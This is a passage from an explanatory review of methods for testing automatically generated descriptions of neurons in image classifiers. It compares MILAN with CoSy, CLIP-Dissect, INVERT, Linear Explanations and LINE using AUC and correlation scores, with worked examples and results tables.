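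### Training on machine-written descriptions

Work on language models has since returned to training a describer on examples, as MILAN did. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B, which are directions in the model's internal activations rather than single neurons. They used existing machine-written descriptions as training labels and gave the describer the feature's direction instead of examples of what activates it. The paper cites MILAN among the automated methods it builds on, and Jacob Andreas worked on both projects.

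They measured how well activations predicted from a description correlated with the real activations, using features held out of training. Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of its own features scored 0.45, compared with 0.43 for the existing labels and 0.34 for copying the label of the most similar training feature. By this measure, a trained describer can do about as well as the labels it learned from. Hernandez and colleagues made no such comparison between MILAN's descriptions and the human annotations behind them.

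## Testing descriptions against what neurons do, 2024–2026

BERTScore compares MILAN's description of a neuron with what people wrote about the same 15 images. Since 2024, researchers have increasingly tested whether the description predicts when the neuron activates. Someone who reads "dog faces" should be able to guess whether the neuron will respond to a new picture. Matching the annotators' wording doesn't guarantee this, because the annotators saw only the images that activated the neuron most strongly. *CoSy* points out that these images may not represent the neuron's usual behaviour.

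The newer tests cover only what makes a neuron activate, not how the neuron then affects the network's output. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* considers the second question equally important but leaves it to future work.

### Why rating the top images is not enough

Bai and colleagues had crowd workers look at a neuron's top images and rate how well a description fitted them. This seems like a direct test of the description, but *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* shows that it can detect only one of two kinds of error. The paper treats a description as a prediction that the neuron will activate on pictures containing the concept and stay inactive on all others. Two quantities measure how well the prediction does:

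recall = (activating pictures that contain the concept) / (all activating pictures)

precision = (activating pictures that contain the concept) / (all pictures that contain the concept)

Workers who see only activating pictures can estimate a description's recall but not its precision, because they never see pictures that contain the concept without activating the neuron.

The paper's example is a neuron that responds to pets. In this larger version with invented numbers, 10,000 pictures include 60 of dogs, 40 of cats and 400 of other animals. The neuron activates only on the 100 pictures of dogs and cats.

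| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dogs" | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| "Pets" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Animals" | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The description "animals" gets perfect recall even though it wrongly predicts a response to 400 pictures. "Dogs" gets perfect precision even though it misses the neuron's responses to cats. Both errors lower intersection over union, the score used in Network Dissection.

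The paper then checked 18 scores for these blind spots, using neurons from vision and language models whose concepts were known. In one check, the researchers randomly removed half of the correct concept labels to imitate a description that is too narrow. In the other, they imitated a description that is too broad by randomly adding as many false labels as there were correct ones. A sound score should fall in both checks. Recall never fell when they added false labels. Only five scores passed both checks, including IoU and correlation.

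Researchers have relied on recall mainly because it requires people to label only the top images, while most other scores require labels for the whole collection.

Weighted PMI, the rule MILAN uses to choose descriptions, handled missing labels well but detected false labels on real neurons only 59% of the time. The paper attributes this to settings such as a small λ, and MILAN's λ is only 0.2. The result applies only loosely to MILAN, because the paper's version of the score sums values for individual images, whereas MILAN scores the whole exemplar set at once. The result is still consistent with the many complaints that MILAN's descriptions are too general.

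### Turning descriptions into pictures

CoSy, short for Concept Synthesis, tests a description by generating pictures of it and checking whether they activate the neuron:

1. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, draws 50 pictures from a prompt such as "realistic photo of a close up of dog faces". For networks trained on scenes, the prompt is simply "photo of" and the description.
2. The network processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs. CoSy averages the neuron's activation map to get one number per picture.
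3. CoSy compares the two sets of numbers.

The main score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which Bai and colleagues also used. If each generated picture is paired with each control picture, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the generated picture activates the neuron more. Suppose three generated pictures produce activations of 5, 2 and 1, and four control pictures produce 4, 1.5, 0.5 and 0. The first generated picture's activation is higher than all four controls, the second's is higher than three and the third's is higher than two, so the AUC is 9/12 = 0.75. A description unrelated to the neuron should score about 0.5. A second score, the mean activation difference, subtracts the control average from the generated average and divides the result by the controls' standard deviation. Here it is (2.67 − 1.5) / 1.78, or about 0.66.

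The team first tried CoSy on output neurons of four ImageNet classifiers, where the class name is the correct description. The correct names had average AUCs of 0.98 or 0.99, while randomly chosen names had 0.44 to 0.49. CoSy therefore distinguishes correct descriptions from wrong ones very well, at least when they name concrete objects.

*CoSy* then compares MILAN with CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, which labels a neuron with the dataset class whose pictures it best separates from other pictures. The table shows the average AUC for 50 randomly chosen neurons in the second-to-last layer of each network.

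| Network | Training images | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO (transformer) | ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet161 | Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50 | Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

MILAN averages 0.56, compared with 0.89 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.88 for INVERT. With 50 neurons per network, MILAN's average on each network has a standard error of 0.03 to 0.04, so its descriptions are clearly better than chance on ResNet18, DINO and the Places365 version of ResNet50, but indistinguishable from chance on the other three networks. The gaps between MILAN and the other methods are too large to be due to the choice of neurons.

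The comparison favours the other two methods in some ways. INVERT chooses labels by their AUC on real photographs, which is nearly what CoSy measures, and three members of the CoSy team had helped develop INVERT. The team also added the names of the dataset's classes to CLIP-Dissect's word list, which helps with neurons so close to the output. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues later ran CoSy with both methods' default vocabularies in *LINE* (2026). On the ImageNet version of ResNet50, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.87 and INVERT 0.88. They chose their own random neurons, so these scores are not exactly comparable with MILAN's 0.44, but both are about twice as high.

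CoSy also often fails to penalise descriptions that are too narrow. In the checks from *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, removing half of the correct labels lowered this kind of AUC for only 53% of neurons, and the mean activation difference for only 60%. For example, if 1% of the control photographs for the pet neuron contain pets, generated pictures of "dogs" and of "pets" both get an AUC of about 0.995, because all of them activate the neuron. If half of the generated pictures of "animals" show pets, that description gets only about 0.75. CoSy therefore correctly penalises "animals" for being too broad, but doesn't penalise "dogs" for being too narrow. MILAN's descriptions tend to be too broad, while those from the other two methods are usually specific, so a score that penalised both errors would probably show a somewhat smaller gap.

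This is hard to fix within CoSy. Some control photographs will contain the described concept without a label for it, so a score sensitive to missing labels would also penalise correct descriptions.

### Correlating activations with the described concept

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used a score that detects both kinds of error. For each picture in a large collection, they take the neuron's activation a and a number c for whether the described concept is present. They then calculate the Pearson correlation:

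ρ = average of [(a − mean of a) × (c − mean of c)] / (standard deviation of a × standard deviation of c)

A value of 1 means the description predicts the activations perfectly, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. For the pet neuron, "pets" scores 1, "dogs" 0.77 and "animals" 0.44.

To choose methods for a study with human raters, the researchers first ran an automatic version of the study on 10,000 ImageNet pictures. SigLIP, a model that matches images with texts like CLIP, estimated whether each picture contained the concept. The neurons came from the last block of a ResNet-50 and the last MLP layer of a ViT-B/16. The table covers methods that describe a neuron with a single concept or phrase, and marks those designed to work from a neuron's activation map.

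| Method | Designed for activation maps | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, using SigLIP | No | 0.241 | 0.297 |
| CLIP-Dissect | No | 0.190 | 0.185 |
| INVERT | No | 0.187 | 0.134 |
| Linear Explanations, using class labels | No | 0.179 | 0.270 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | No | 0.153 | 0.105 |
| MAIA | No | 0.140 | 0.150 |
| Network Dissection | Yes | 0.124 | 0.034 |
| MILAN | Yes | 0.092 | 0.019 |

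MILAN comes last on both networks. Its average correlation on ResNet-50 is 0.092, with a standard error of 0.002, so its descriptions do carry some information about the neurons. But that correlation accounts for less than 1% of the variation in a neuron's activation. Even the best method's 0.241 accounts for only about 6%, so no single phrase predicts much of what these neurons do.

A description can score this low and still be true of every top image. About 118 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds. Suppose a neuron activates on all pictures of one breed and nothing else, and its description is "dogs". Every picture that activates the neuron shows a dog, so recall is perfect. But more than 99% of dog pictures don't activate it, and the correlation is only 0.087. MILAN's average on ResNet-50 is therefore about what one would expect if its descriptions were all correct but far too broad.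 A mixture of good and completely wrong descriptions could produce the same average.

Network Dissection scored higher than MILAN here. Hernandez and colleagues had found the reverse with BERTScore on the closely related ResNet152, where MILAN scored 0.35 and Network Dissection 0.25. Training MILAN to write like the annotators evidently raised its similarity to human descriptions much more than it improved its predictions.

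Linear Explanations, the winning method, looks for concepts that fit a neuron's whole range of activations. Its top-scoring version had an advantage because it uses SigLIP to find those concepts, and SigLIP was also used to score the descriptions. Two of the researchers had developed the method themselves. The human study was a partial check on this advantage.

Such a study is expensive to do properly. Having three raters check each of the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set, at $0.004 per rating, would cost $600 for one description. Raters also made mistakes about 13% of the time, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 pictures, these raters would correctly mark about 44 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 others.

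To reduce the cost, Oikarinen and colleagues mainly showed raters the pictures that should affect the correlation most, judging by the neuron's activation and SigLIP's estimate, and reweighted the answers to remove the resulting bias. To account for mistakes in the ratings, they combined them with a prior probability that the concept was present. This cut the cost to $0.72 per description, or $720 for five methods on 100 neurons in each network. They could not afford to include every method, so they chose the five that had done best in the automatic test, which left out MILAN.

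Linear Explanations still came first when every picture had the same low prior, so that SigLIP did not influence how the ratings were combined. It scored 0.178 on ResNet-50 and 0.151 on ViT-B/16. Methods that did well in automatic tests generally did well with human raters too, so MILAN would probably have ranked low.

The study also shows that the recall problem can affect how methods compare. When Bai and colleagues asked workers to rate descriptions of top images, Describe-and-Dissect beat CLIP-Dissect by a wide margin on ResNet-50. When measured by correlation, Describe-and-Dissect (0.158) and CLIP-Dissect (0.150) scored about the same on ResNet-50, and CLIP-Dissect scored higher on ViT-B/16 (0.123 to 0.067). Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that methods based on large language models describe the strongest activations too specifically to fit the weaker ones. Their version of Describe-and-Dissect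 used a different language model, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole change.

### Possible explanations for MILAN's low scores

MILAN's low scores could partly reflect how these tests work. For instance, some of its descriptions are poor prompts for image generators. *CoSy* gives "white areas", "nothing" and "similar patterns" as examples, and says such phrases probably contributed a lot to MILAN's results. "White areas" might accurately describe what a neuron responds to, but a generator prompted for a close-up of white areas could produce almost anything.

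An earlier experiment supports this explanation. Rott Shaham and colleagues had GPT-4 turn each description into prompts for specific pictures before generating the images, and MILAN's descriptions then predicted activations reasonably well in all three models tested. That test also differed from CoSy in other ways, so the prompts may not fully explain the better result. Better prompts also wouldn't fix descriptions such as "nothing" or "similar patterns", which are no more informative to a person than to an image generator. The low correlations can't be due to the image generator, because that test uses real photographs, though SigLIP may be poor at judging whether a photograph contains "white areas".

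Another possible problem is that both tests average a neuron's activations over each picture, whereas MILAN describes regions. Suppose a neuron's map has 49 positions. In one picture, a small bell produces an activation of 9.8 at a single position and zero elsewhere, for an average of 0.2. In another, a faint response of 0.5 at every position gives an average of 0.5. Images in MILAN's training data are ranked by peak activation, so "bells" would be a natural description, but the second picture has the higher average. CLIP-Dissect chooses its labels using averages, so this could account for part of its lead on convolutional networks.

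Averaging the activation maps probably doesn't account for most of MILAN's poor result. ResNets themselves average these maps just before the output layer, so for neurons in the last block, the average is the value that affects the classification. Network Dissection also describes regions, but it beat MILAN on ResNet-50.

In the last layer of ViT-B/16, only one token, which represents the whole picture, affects the classification, so each neuron produces a single number instead of an activation map. For methods that require a map, Oikarinen and colleagues used one with the same value everywhere. They acknowledge that the methods are not meant to work this way and that this may have lowered their correlations. A mask made from such a map covers either the whole picture or none of it, so MILAN had no information about which part to describe.

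The results fit this explanation fairly well. From ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16, correlation fell by 79% for MILAN, 73% for Network Dissection and 67% for Compositional Explanations, all of which rely on maps. Among the methods that don't need a map, several improved, and the largest fall was 53%, for a version of INVERT that combines several concepts. MILAN's 0.019 on the transformer is therefore weak evidence about how well the method works when used as intended. The flat map doesn't affect the ResNet-50 result, where MILAN received real maps. CoSy may have had a similar problem, since the average-pooling layers it tested also output one number per channel, unless the team took MILAN's masks from the layer before.

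The tests also focus on late layers, where neurons in ImageNet classifiers often respond to particular animals or objects. This suits methods that choose descriptions from class names or long lists of nouns. Oikarinen and colleagues say that Network Dissection and related methods might do better on early layers or on networks trained on scenes. The same could be true of MILAN, whose annotators often described colours and textures.

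The evidence on early layers is not encouraging, though. *CoSy* also tested 50 neurons from each of ResNet18's four blocks, and MILAN's score stayed near 0.5. This result is inconclusive because image generators have difficulty drawing the colours and textures that early neurons respond to. Rott Shaham and colleagues found MILAN and MAIA almost equal in the first three blocks of ResNet-152, but in the first two, no method's descriptions predicted activations well. MILAN may be no worse than its rivals in early layers only because they all do badly there.

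The correlation of 0.092 on ResNet-50 is the hardest result to attribute to the test's design, because the test used no image generator or flat maps and covered all 2,048 neurons in the block. Averaging and the choice of a late layer may have lowered MILAN's score, but overly broad descriptions are a simpler explanation and are consistent with the findings of several other studies.

### LINE and the evaluations of 2026

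Zaigrajew and colleagues discuss MILAN as earlier work but do not test it. They compare their method, LINE, with CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, which had done best on CoSy, and with the newer Describe-and-Dissect. They say, without giving measurements, that MILAN is too narrow and often misses broad concepts, which is the opposite of the usual criticism. MILAN's most recent scores on tests of this kind appear to be those from 2025.

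LINE searches for a description by trial and error:

1. It starts with a list of ten ImageNet class names, five that fit the neuron best and five chosen at random, each with a score.
2. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the list and proposes a new concept.
3. Stable Diffusion XL draws five pictures of the concept, and their average activation becomes its score.
4. The concept joins the list, and the process repeats ten times.
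5. The language model proposes one more concept that summarises the best three, and LINE outputs the highest-scoring concept on the list.

For one neuron, the highest-scoring starting concepts were "pool table" (0.88) and "dumbbell" (0.72). In the third round, the language model generated "weightlifting", which scored 1.46 and became the neuron's description.

The next table gives averages over 100 neurons from each of six networks. It includes a version of LINE that uses a different image generator (FLUX) and one that skips the search and outputs the best concept on the starting list.

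| Method | CoSy AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| LINE with FLUX | 0.93 | 0.046 |
| LINE without the search | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 |

LINE clearly leads on CoSy, but it searches for descriptions whose generated pictures activate the neuron strongly, which is almost exactly what CoSy measures. By default, it even uses the same image generator as CoSy. Switching to FLUX lowered LINE's AUC only slightly, so the shared generator is not the main reason for its lead. Zaigrajew and colleagues added the correlation test to check that LINE's results did not come only from exploiting CoSy.

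That test supports LINE less strongly. The search raised the AUC, the score it resembles, by 0.05 but the correlation by only 0.002. Describe-and-Dissect had higher correlations than LINE on both networks trained on Places365 (0.064 versus 0.051 and 0.057 versus 0.036). A bug in Describe-and-Dissect's code also affected its results on the two transformers, which may have lowered its overall average.

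The correlations are much lower than those that Oikarinen and colleagues reported. For the last block of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.190 in their study and 0.033 in this one, while Describe-and-Dissect scored 0.153 and 0.066. LINE's 0.081 is below the 0.092 that MILAN got in 2025, but this doesn't mean that MILAN is better, because every method tested in both studies scored much lower in this one. Both teams used SigLIP and ImageNet photographs, so the cause may be a detail such as how they converted SigLIP's output into a number for each picture. Correlations from different studies are evidently not comparable, even when the described procedures look the same.

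It is therefore unclear which method is best. LINE leads on CoSy, and Linear Explanations led the 2025 correlation tests, but Zaigrajew and colleagues did not include Linear Explanations in their comparison. Of the four methods they tested, only LINE kept an AUC above 0.8 in every early layer.

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) also scores labels with SigLIP, but covers other kinds of units and images. It labels both ResNet channels and features from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to split a layer's activity into parts that are easier to interpret. It also includes a case study on photographs of skin lesions. MILAN's annotators had no contrastive examples, and the paper examines whether a vision-language model writes better labels when its prompt includes them for comparison with the activating images.
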